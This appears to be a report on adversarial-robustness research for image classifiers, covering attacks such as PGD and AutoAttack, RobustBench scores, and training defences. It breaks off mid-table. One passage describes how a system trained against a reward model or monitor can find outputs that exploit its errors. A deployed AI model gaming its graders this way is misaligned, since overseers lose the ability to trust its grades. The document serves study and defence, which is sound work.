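# Adversarial robustness as a test of whether precisely stated safety problems get solved

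## The problem, and the belief it puts to the test

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, which assign pictures labels such as "cat" or "truck". A classifier may label more than nine in ten ordinary photographs correctly and still fail on nearly all of them after an attacker changes the pixels by amounts a person would hardly notice. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep returning the right label under such an attack, and researchers have worked on it steadily since 2013.

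Few problems related to AI safety have been stated as precisely as adversarial robustness. One line of mathematics defines what the attacker can do, success is measured as a percentage, and anyone with a computer can try to break a claimed defence. The problem's history is therefore evidence about whether stating a safety problem precisely gets it solved.

### The first attacks

Spammers were evading automatic filters years before anyone attacked a modern neural network, for instance by disguising the words that filters look for. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013, turned this kind of evasion into an optimisation problem. The detectors it attacks give each file a score, positive for malicious and negative for harmless. The attacker starts with a malicious file and uses the gradient to change it in the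 direction that lowers the score fastest, while staying within a fixed distance of the original.

Biggio and colleagues tried this on PDF files carrying malware. The detector counted keywords in the file's structure, and they let the attacker only add keywords because deleting content tends to corrupt a PDF. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get past a linear detector. An attacker who could not see the detector did only slightly worse after training a stand-in on 100 sample files. Against neural networks, the attack stalled because their gradients were close to zero over wide regions, which made them look much more robust than they were. The attack did better once the researchers added a term that pulled the search towards typical harmless files. Later researchers many times mistook a stalled attack for a robust model.

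Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network return a particular wrong label, and found one for every image they tried on every network they studied. AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich", though the alterations were barely visible.

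Their experiment with handwritten digits shows that the size of the change matters much less than its direction. Random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left a classifier with 51% accuracy, while targeted changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Digits altered to fool one simple linear classifier also fooled a network with two hidden layers 35.9% of the time, while random noise of the same average size never fooled that network. An attacker can thus sometimes succeed without access to the model under attack.

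### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that even a plain linear model is vulnerable if its input has enough dimensions. Earlier explanations had instead attributed the vulnerability to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

CIFAR-10, the standard dataset in this field, consists of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs with three colour values per pixel, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the image "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Some of the weights are 0.01 and the rest are −0.01, and the attacker can change each number in the image by at most 8/255, or about 0.031.

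To reduce the total, the attacker lowers every number with a positive weight and raises every number with a negative one. Each change shifts the total by only 0.031 × 0.01, or about 0.0003, but all 3,072 shifts are in the same direction and add up to about 0.96. If the attacker picks each direction by coin toss instead, most of the shifts cancel. The total then typically moves by one shift times the square root of 3,072 (about 55), or roughly 0.017.

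If a photograph has a total of 0.5, the usual logistic formula gives a 62% probability of "cat". Random noise moves the total to about 0.48 or 0.52, which doesn't change the label. The aligned change moves it to −0.46, which lowers the probability of "cat" to 39% and flips the label. Doubling the number of pixel values would double the aligned shift but increase the random one by only about 40%, which is why high-dimensional inputs favour the attacker.

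Real classifiers behave much like this. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The aligned change, with a larger allowance of 0.25 per pixel, raised the error rate to 99%. For a neural network, which has no single weight per pixel, they used the gradient of the loss instead. The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce, and it is high when the model is confidently wrong. Their fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the full allowance in whichever direction raises the loss, and needs only one gradient computation. One of their networks mislabelled 89.4% of the resulting digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training on randomly noisy digits hardly helped, as one would expect from the arithmetic, and the error rate stayed between 86% and 90%.

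The linear explanation is incomplete for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its central assumption, that a network is close to linear around a given image, and found that an image and its attacked version lie in different linear regions. The network was less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. So the sum above is exact for linear classifiers but only a rough guide for deep ones, although the attack works on both.

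### The threat model and the objective

"Small changes that fool the model" is still too loose a definition to build a benchmark on. Researchers make it more precise with a threat model, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They point out that without a threat model, nobody can properly test a claim of robustness, because either no experiment could contradict it or almost any experiment would.

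In the standard CIFAR-10 version, the attacker's goal is to make the model give any wrong label. The attacker can change all 3,072 values in each image, but none by more than 8/255, a limit called the perturbation budget and written ε (epsilon). The attacker also has white-box access, meaning they can see the model's weights and compute its gradients. This assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that a defence should hold up even when the enemy knows how it works.

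Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's task as a single formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, δ the attacker's change and L the loss. In the inner part, the attacker finds the change to each image, within the budget, that makes the loss as large as possible. In the outer part, the defender chooses the weights that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average. Ordinary training uses the same formula without the inner maximum.

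A classifier's clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test images it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy is the percentage it still labels correctly after the attacker has changed each one in the worst way the budget allows.

Nobody can find that worst change exactly in a large network, so researchers approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack begins at a random point within the budget and repeats one update:

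$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The sign of the gradient gives the direction that raises the loss, α is the step size, and Π clips the result back into the budget. Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 on the usual 0-to-255 scale, with a budget of 8. The attacker can therefore move a pixel value of 120 to anywhere from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 125 and the gradient there is positive, the first step moves it to 127. If the gradient is still positive, the second step would take it to 129, which is outside the budget, so Π clips it to 128. All 3,072 values move this way at once, and the attack then computes a new gradient from the new image.

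Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They also used PGD for adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. The resulting CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unmodified images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% against the one-step fast gradient sign method, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

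The last three figures are for the same network under the same budget. They differ because weak attacks miss changes that stronger ones find, so robust accuracy measured with real attacks is only an upper bound on the true value.

### Why it counted as a safety problem

The most obvious reason to study adversarial robustness is to defend against attackers with something to gain, such as a malware author who wants a malicious file to pass as harmless. Carlini and colleagues give two other reasons, which apply even without an attacker. The first is to test how a system behaves in the worst case. If it fails once in a billion tries, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but someone deliberately searching for it may find it. The second is to measure the gap between models and people. Classifiers that match or beat humans on ordinary images can do no better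 than guessing after changes that don't affect people, which suggests that models and people reach their answers in different ways.

Researchers concerned with more advanced AI have another reason to care about robustness. Many plans for controlling a powerful system rely on a second model to watch or grade it. A common example is a reward model, a network that learns to predict which outputs people would approve of. Its predictions then steer the main system's training. Training pushes the main system towards whatever gets a high grade, including outputs that the reward model grades highly by mistake. Such outputs are in effect adversarial examples, and they can arise without a human attacker. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that most of the popular proposals have this weakness. Its writers saw "only modest progress"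 on robustness despite heavy attention. They put the chance of a solution before AI transforms society at 20%, and the chance that none ever comes at 35%. These are personal guesses, and they set a low bar by counting the problem as solved if nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe.

Two well-known lists of safety problems treat robustness in its exact form quite differently, although for these reasons one might expect it to be near the top of any such list.

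*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) does not include adversarial robustness among its five problems. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as unintended harm from poor design, so deliberate attacks fall outside its scope. It leaves attacks on models to "security", which it lists as a related field. One of the five problems, robustness to distributional change, sounds similar but concerns inputs that differ from the training data even though nobody has tampered with them. The paper does discuss adversarial examples under reward hacking, where a system earns a high reward in a way its designer did not intend. It warns that learned reward functions may be vulnerable to adversarial examples and suggests adversarial training as a partial remedy.

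In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which shares two authors with the earlier list, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) do give adversarial robustness its own section. They also call for robust reward functions, because a system trained to maximise a learned reward will tend to find errors in that reward. But they ask researchers to study attacks that people can see and attacks that nobody has specified in advance, rather than adopting the exact problem as the goal. A malware author, for example, has no need to keep a file almost identical to a harmless one.

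The exact problem came from machine-learning research on attacks, and neither list set it as the target. It is a simplified stand-in for what the safety researchers wanted. Carlini and colleagues accept this but still defend the stand-in. They argue that robustness to small pixel changes would not guarantee robustness to realistic attacks, but that a model without the first will almost certainly lack the second. By that argument, a field that cannot solve the benchmark has little reason to be confident about anything harder.

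### The belief under test

The belief is that a problem with a precisely defined adversary, an exact score and results that are easy to check should see faster progress than a vague one. People seldom state it as a general claim, though its parts are easy to find. Amodei and colleagues complained that talk of extreme scenarios could become speculative and lack precision, and chose problems that were ready for experiments. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that work on simplified problems "helps drive progress", but cautioned against settling on any one simplification. Mądry and colleagues came closest to a prediction. They said that their formula supplied "a clear goal" and a "quantitative measure" of robustness, and that their results suggested that "secure neural networks are within reach". They called their CIFAR-10 figures far from satisfactory, but expected more work in the same direction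 to produce robust networks for that dataset.

The adversary here is defined as precisely as the belief requires, but it is more doubtful that checking is easy, because only failure is easy to confirm. An attacker can show that a defence fails on an image by producing one altered copy, which anyone can check by running the classifier once. Showing that the defence holds means ruling out every change the budget allows. With 17 whole-number settings for most pixel values and 3,072 values in the image, there are around 10 to the power of 3,780 possible pictures. Mathematical shortcuts exist for some models, but Carlini and colleagues describe the exact calculation as usually intractable. So a researcher who announces a robust classifier can usually report only that the attacks tried so far have failed, with no quick proof like the single multiplication that confirms the factors of a large number.

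The belief is also comparative, so slow progress on adversarial robustness cannot refute it alone. Progress on vaguely stated problems might have been even slower. Testing the belief therefore requires comparing this record with cases such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to produce what its developer trained it to withhold.

Progress in this field can be measured in several ways. The most visible measure is how far the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 budget has risen on a public leaderboard. A stricter measure counts only gains that hold up after someone who knows how the defence works has tried to break it. The measure that matters most outside research is whether the systems people rely on have become harder to fool. A published score can rise because of a defence that is later broken, and a defence that holds up on small photographs may not make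 those systems any safer.

Where progress is missing, there are four main candidate explanations:

- Flawed evaluation: researchers tested their defences with attacks that were too weak, and so spent years building on results that were false.
- Cost: the known methods work, but each further gain takes far more data and computing power than the last.
- Intrinsic hardness: robust classification may demand more data, more computation or a greater loss of clean accuracy than ordinary classification does, whatever method one uses.
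- A badly chosen target: the benchmark may reward the wrong kind of robustness, or include altered images that no longer show what their labels say, so that a perfect score is neither possible nor worth having.

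## The record of robust accuracy since 2018

Comparing defences from different years requires a fixed test, because a network's score depends on how strong the attack is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a test that anyone can run without choosing settings. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, then built a public leaderboard of the same name based on AutoAttack. The leaderboard also covers models from before 2020, so the scores for 2018 and 2019 come from the same test as the later ones.

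### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein set out to fix two weaknesses in PGD. One is that its results depend heavily on the step size, which the user has to choose. With a fixed step, the loss usually stops rising after a few iterations, so running the attack longer barely strengthens it.

Their replacement, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size during the attack. Its first step is twice the budget, or 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, whereas Mądry and colleagues used 2. At set checkpoints it counts how many steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. If fewer than three-quarters did, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far. It does the same if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since the previous checkpoint. In a run of 100 iterations the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack searches widely at first and then refines what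 it has found. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models, using the usual loss, and it beat the best of the six on 32 models.

The other weakness is the loss that PGD usually uses, cross-entropy. A classifier gives each label a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks toward zero as the probability of the correct label approaches 100%.

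Suppose a classifier's top three scores for a photograph of a cat are 10 for "cat", 7 for "dog" and 4 for "deer", with the rest far behind. The probability of "cat" is then about 95%, and the gradient is usable. If the classifier's designer multiplies every score by 100, the label stays the same for every image, but the probability of "cat" is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1 and the gradient to exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the classifier looks robust. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model with this fault. Almost every entry in its gradient was zero, and dividing its scores by a constant made PGD's estimate of its robustness much more accurate.

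They therefore added a second loss, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\text{DLR loss} = -\,\frac{s_{\text{correct}} - s_{\text{best wrong}}}{s_{\text{first}} - s_{\text{third}}}$$

The numerator is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the wrong labels, and the denominator is the highest score overall minus the third-highest. For the cat photograph, the loss is −(10 − 7)/(10 − 4), or −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 does not change the loss. The loss is positive only when a wrong label scores higher than the correct one.

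AutoAttack runs its four attacks in order and passes on only the images that have survived so far:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
2. Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the new loss, which pushes the image towards one particular wrong label at a time. CIFAR-10 has ten labels, so the attack tries all nine wrong ones.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label instead of the highest loss within the budget. It also tries nine targets.
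4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes and watches the model's output, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

The first three attacks use 100 iterations per run. The fourth is included mainly for models whose misleading gradients make the others less effective. An image counts towards robust accuracy if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

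### What the leaderboard admits

A fixed test encourages defences that stop standard attacks without making models more robust. Croce and colleagues therefore accept only models that meet three conditions, each of which rules out one type of these defences.

The model must have useful gradients. Some defences round pixel values to a few levels before classification, so a tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the output, and the gradient is zero. An attacker then needs either a gradient-free method, which is generally weaker, or a substitute gradient built for that one defence, which is hard to standardise. Croce and colleagues knew of no defence relying on zero gradients alone that would have been competitive.

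Randomness is also forbidden. A model that adds noise may give the same image different labels on different runs, which makes "robust accuracy" ambiguous. The noise also makes the attacker's gradient estimates unreliable.

Finally, the forward pass, the computation that turns an image into a label, must not contain an optimisation loop. Some defences solve a small optimisation problem for each image before classifying it. To attack such a model with gradients, an attacker has to trace the effect of each pixel through every step of the optimisation, which is very difficult or takes a huge amount of computation.

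Croce and colleagues admit that these rules could bias the leaderboard, but say they would rather have reliable scores than accept every kind of defence. The series below therefore shows the best models among those that can be evaluated with a standard test.

Researchers who submit a model must also publish a paper and share the trained network, and the maintainers then run AutoAttack on it. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks, since a gradient-free attack shouldn't do better than gradient-based ones. Anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed model, and the leaderboard then shows the lower result in a separate column, "best known robust accuracy".

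### The CIFAR-10 series

In April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 defended CIFAR-10 models for the 8/255 budget. The table gives the highest best-known robust accuracy for each year in which the record rose.

| Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | No |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | Yes |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | Yes |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% | Yes |
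| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | No, but 50 million synthetic images |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | No, but 300 million synthetic images |

"Extra data" means training data from outside the standard CIFAR-10 training set. The leaderboard labels the last two models "no", although both trained on many images that another model had generated.

The 2018 entry is the network of Mądry and colleagues. Their paper reported a robust accuracy of 45.8% against twenty steps of PGD, and years of better attacks have lowered that figure by less than two points. The paper and the leaderboard may have tested two trained copies of the same design, since the clean accuracies differ slightly (87.3% in the paper and 87.14% on the leaderboard). An undefended network on the same leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero, so the largest single advance, from zero to 44%, came before the series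 begins.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) holds the 2024 record. MeanSparse, a later entry, has a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%, but a stronger attack lowered its accuracy to 73.10%.

The leaderboard has no entries newer than 2024, though at least one higher score has appeared since. In 2025, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reported 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean accuracy. They describe this as 3.9 points above the previous best, but their comparison is with the 71.07% model from 2023. It is 1.3 points above the 2024 record.

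Wu and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their own model. RobustBench had not listed the model by April 2026, and no independent attack on it seems to have appeared. The result is plausible because the model is a standard vision transformer (a type of network that has largely replaced older designs on larger image datasets), trained with an established form of adversarial training, and it has no unusual component of the kind that tends to make AutoAttack overestimate robustness. Still, the result is a self-reported upper bound on the model's robust accuracy, and the 73.71% figure has had more outside scrutiny.

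The lack of newer entries is weak evidence that the problem has become harder. Researchers may simply have lost interest in the benchmark.

### A steep climb, then a slow one

The best score rose by 21.8 points between 2018 and 2020, or about 11 points a year, and by 7.8 points between 2020 and 2024, or about 2 points a year. The record set in March 2021 stood for almost two years, until a paper from February 2023 raised it to 70.69%.

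Some slowdown in points is unavoidable, since a score can't keep rising by 11 points a year when it has only 34 left to gain. The error, meaning the share of images the model gets wrong after the attack, is a fairer measure. It fell by more than half, from 56% in 2018 to 26% in 2024, but progress still slowed. The error shrank by about 22% a year in the first two years and by only about 6% a year in the next four.

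Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many published defences, drew a pessimistic conclusion from the same curve in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to AI alignment researchers. When AutoAttack came out in 2020, the best scores lay roughly on a straight line. He was fairly optimistic then because extending the line suggested something like 90% by the time of his talk, but he said that "we plateaued" instead.

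The scores in the table support his extrapolation. Carlini used a logit scale, which plots the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a score p, so a projected score can't exceed 100%. On this scale 44.04% is −0.24 and 65.87% is 0.66, a rise of about 0.45 a year. Four more years at that rate would have given 2.45, or 92%. The actual score for 2024 was 73.71%.

He set this against more than nine thousand papers in ten years. That number overstates the effort on this benchmark, because it covers all research on adversarial examples, including attacks. Comparing the growth in papers with the growth in accuracy is more informative. In late 2020, the front page of RobustBench put the number of papers at more than 2,000, and the best score in its table was 65.87%. The literature then grew roughly fourfold, while the best score rose by about 8 points.

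The record plateaued in 2021 and 2022 but rose by another 7 points between early 2023 and 2024, so "plateau" is too strong a word for the whole period after 2020. Carlini's tentative explanation was that the field may have picked too hard a problem by giving the attacker full access to the model and control over every pixel.

### Whether "modest" is fair

Specialists have described much the same numbers with varying optimism. FAR.AI's writers saw "only modest progress" in 2023. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* calls the rise from 44% to 71% "significant progress", but the resulting state of the art "still far from satisfactory". Bartoldson and colleagues call the problem "long-studied, yet still unsolved".

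Robust accuracy is much higher than it was in 2018. The 2018 network labelled 87.14% of the test images correctly before any attack, and still labelled about half of those correctly under attack. The 2024 network labelled a larger share of the unattacked images correctly, and 79% of those labels stayed correct under attack. Higher accuracy on unattacked images therefore explains only a small part of the gain.

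The gain also doesn't seem to come from researchers fitting their models to one much-used test set. Croce and colleagues ran the same attack on leaderboard models using images from variants of CIFAR-10, including a newly sampled test set and one with images from a different source. Models that were more robust on the original images were generally more robust on the variants too. That analysis predates the 2023 and 2024 records, so it covers the earlier, faster gains better than the later, slower ones.

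The result is still poor relative to what a defender needs. An attacker with full access can fool the best listed model on about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right. Bartoldson and colleagues predict a ceiling near 90% robust accuracy. If they are right, the best model has 16 points left to gain, rather than the 26 that separate it from a perfect score.

"Modest" is a fair description of the period since 2020, but it is too harsh for 2018 to 2020, when the best score rose by half its starting value. "Modest" is also fair compared with what people expected, since Mądry and colleagues thought robust networks for this dataset were within reach.

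### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Progress on CIFAR-10 might have slowed because of something peculiar to that dataset, which the two other datasets on the leaderboard can help check. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size but 100 possible labels. With the same 8/255 budget, the best score on RobustBench is 42.66%, from a 2023 model with a clean accuracy of 75.22%. The best entry from 2020 has 36.88%, about 6 points lower, so the gain was similar to that on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues report 44.07% for their own model, again without an outside check.

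ImageNet has larger photographs and 1,000 possible labels, and its standard budget is half as large, at 4/255. Among the downloadable models that Croce and colleagues publish with the leaderboard, the top-scoring one dates from December 2023 and has a best-known score of 59.68% and a clean accuracy of 78.62%.

The ImageNet scores do not show the same slowdown. The best model from 2020 in that collection reached 38.14%, so robust accuracy rose by more than 21 points in about three years, as much as CIFAR-10 gained between 2018 and 2020. Some of this was probably catching up. The collection has only a handful of ImageNet entries from 2019 and 2020, all using an older family of networks. The smaller budget also makes the task easier than it would be at 8/255. Even so, the field as a whole did not stand still after 2020, although progress slowed on CIFAR-10, the best-studied benchmark.

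### The cost in clean accuracy

A robust classifier must also classify ordinary images well, but papers on robustness seldom report how much of this "clean" accuracy their models lose. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calculated this for 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench by subtracting the accuracy of an ordinary, or "vanilla", model from each model's clean accuracy.

The answer depends on which ordinary model is used for comparison, so Bunzel used several references, including the best published result on the dataset, the median published result, the best result up to the year the robust model appeared, and an ordinary model with the same architecture. The table gives the average difference for two of these. The second row uses a different kind of budget, ℓ2, which limits the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel value.

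| Benchmark | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Against the best ordinary model | Against the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 points | −7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 points | −3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 points | −17.47 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 points | −8.52 points |

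The last column best isolates the effect of robust training, but it is partly an estimate. For 94 of the 184 matched models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact architecture and used the accuracy of a related one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap narrows to 13.96 points, while the two CIFAR-10 gaps grow slightly.

The averages also include some very weak models. The 98 models in the first row include several whose accuracy AutoAttack reduces to almost zero, and one small network, built so that its robustness could be proved, with a clean accuracy of just 44.73%. The ten most robust models on each benchmark are a better guide to how far robust models currently trail ordinary ones in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 their clean accuracy averages 93.65%, 5.85 points below that of the best ordinary model. The gaps are 21.21 points on CIFAR-100 and 13.06 on ImageNet.

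The 2024 record holder gets 6.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images wrong, about thirteen times as many as the best ordinary model, which is right 99.5% of the time. That is a gap of 6 points. The record holder is only 1.1 points behind the undefended network that RobustBench lists for comparison, but that network is an older and smaller design. Someone choosing a classifier today would compare the record holder with the 99.5% model, so the 6-point gap is the more realistic measure of the accuracy given up for robustness.

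That loss of clean accuracy has shrunk over time on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy rose with robust accuracy at every step of the record, from 87.14% to 93.68%. Bunzel found a similar improvement on ImageNet, where the average clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. The best ordinary ImageNet model had reached 91% by 2022.

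## How the gains were made, and what they cost to train

The leading CIFAR-10 models all use some form of adversarial training, and the procedure is still close to the one Mądry and colleagues described in 2017. Later researchers gained a few points by changing the loss and other details of training, and considerably more by training on more images and for longer.

### One training step

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained more than 150 robust networks to find out which details matter. One step of their basic procedure goes as follows:

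1. Take a batch of 128 images from the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set.
2. Attack every image in the batch with ten steps of PGD, using the network's current weights.
3. Run the network on the attacked images and compute the loss against the correct labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, treating the attacked images as fixed, and move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

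The next step does the same with a new batch. The attack has to start over at each step, because a change that fooled the model with its old weights may not fool it with the new ones. One pass through all 50,000 images is an epoch, and 200 epochs take about 78,000 steps.

Ordinary training needs one forward pass per batch to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Each step of PGD needs another pair of passes, because the gradient changes as the attack changes the image. Ten attack steps and one weight update need eleven pairs, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation. Even a fairly small network, with 36 million weights, took Gowal and colleagues about an hour and a half to train on 32 cores of Google's specialised TPU chips.

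Gowal and colleagues warn that shortening the attack to fewer than seven steps often produces gradient masking unless one takes special care. The network's gradients then become uninformative, so it withstands weak attacks without being robust. They found no significant improvement from using more than ten steps. Others have looked for attacks that need less compute. *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 paper, applied adversarial training to an image generator. Its method performed as well as three-step PGD or better, and trained 2.6 times as fast. This is only indirect evidence for classifiers, which have to withstand much stronger attacks than the ones used in training.

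### The TRADES loss

Plain adversarial training uses only attacked images, so the designer can't directly control how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, addressed this by splitting a model's errors under attack into two parts. The natural error is the share of images the model gets wrong before any attack. The boundary error is the share it gets right before an attack but that an allowed change can push across a nearby boundary between two labels. The 2018 network on RobustBench, with 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy, has a natural error of 12.86% and a boundary error of 43.10%.

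Reducing one part can increase the other, as Zhang and colleagues show with a toy example. Each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the line is divided into strips of width ε whose correct labels alternate between positive and negative. A classifier that follows the strips is always right on unaltered inputs, but an attacker who can move each input by ε can always reach a neighbouring strip and make it wrong. A classifier that ignores its input and always answers "positive" is wrong only half the time, even under attack.

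The TRADES loss has one term for each part of the error:

$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = L_{\text{CE}}(f(x),\, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D_{\text{KL}}\left(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\right)$$

Here f(x) is the set of probabilities the network gives to the possible labels. The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss on the unaltered image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the attack changes the probabilities, and is zero if they stay the same. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 90% before an attack and 60% after it. The network still labels the image a cat, but the second term is positive, so training pushes the boundary further from the image. This term doesn't use the correct label, so it only trains the network to give the same answer before and after the attack.

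The weight β sets how much steadiness counts relative to accuracy. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) found that raising β from 2 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 92.46% to 91.12% and raised robust accuracy from 62.32% to 63.35%. Raising it further to 8 lowered both.

### Overfitting and early stopping

Zhang and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of about 57%, compared with at most 47% for a set of earlier defences. Much of that apparent advantage was due to when they stopped training.

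A network overfits when it keeps improving on its training images while getting worse on new ones. This is rarely a serious problem in ordinary deep learning, and practitioners usually train for as long as they can. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that it is a serious problem in adversarial training. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust accuracy on test images throughout. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after epoch 100, when the training schedule first cut the learning rate (the size of each weight update). By the end it had fallen to 48.6%, while performance on the training images kept improving. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

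The published TRADES result, 56.6% against the same kind of attack, came from a network saved near its peak. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its accuracy also fell, to 49.4%. TRADES at its peak is 8 points better than plain adversarial training at the end of training, but shows no gain over plain adversarial training at its peak. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping, which means keeping the network from its best epoch, could match almost all the recent improvements on plain adversarial training.

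That conclusion is slightly too strong. Rice and colleagues chose the best epoch using the test images, which inflates the result, and they measured robustness with only ten steps of PGD. Gowal and colleagues chose the epoch using separate images and tested with stronger attacks. TRADES still beat plain adversarial training, by 51.91% to 50.80%, though its clean accuracy was 2.1 points lower. Another new loss, MART, held up less well. One network trained with it scored 71.08% against twenty steps of PGD but only 60.63% against the stronger attacks.

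Rice and colleagues also tried to reduce the overfitting with standard remedies, such as penalising large weights or masking parts of each image, but none of them beat early stopping. Only adding unlabelled images looked promising, though performance then varied widely from epoch to epoch.

Wang and colleagues later found much clearer evidence that a shortage of images was to blame for the overfitting. They trained the same network with different numbers of computer-generated images. With none, robust accuracy fell from a best of 54.37% to 45.29% by the end of training. With 100,000 it fell from 58.85% to 53.42%, and with 500,000 it didn't fall, staying close to 62.8%. Enough extra images eliminate the overfitting, though researchers still debate its exact cause.

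### One architecture, seven training runs

Robust networks have also grown larger over the years, so the fairest way to measure what extra images contributed is to compare networks with the same architecture. Three papers trained WideResNet-70-16, an image network with 70 layers and 267 million weights.

Gowal and colleagues trained the network in 2020 both on CIFAR-10 alone and with 500,000 more photographs from a web collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. The added photographs had to resemble those in CIFAR-10, and because they had no reliable labels, an ordinary classifier labeled them. In a test on a smaller network, increasing the number of added photographs from 200,000 to 500,000 raised robust accuracy by 1.8 points, but increasing it to a million lowered accuracy slightly, probably because the extra photographs were less relevant.

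The collection was later withdrawn because it contained offensive images. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) replaced the photographs with images from a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. They trained the generator only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, labeled its output with an ordinary classifier, and then trained the robust network on a mixture of generated and original images.

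Gowal and colleagues argue that images derived from the training set can add to it because they are varied and do not simply duplicate the old ones. For each new image, they found the closest match among training images, test images and other new images. Blending pairs of training images, a common way to enlarge a dataset, produced images whose closest match was a training image 90% of the time. For the diffusion model the figure was 29%, the same as for test images. Even very blurry images, drawn from a simple statistical fit to each class, improved robust accuracy by 0.9 points.

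Wang and colleagues used a newer diffusion model in 2023. The table shows the results for the same architecture.

| Study | Images added | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | None | 200 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 500,000 real | 400 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
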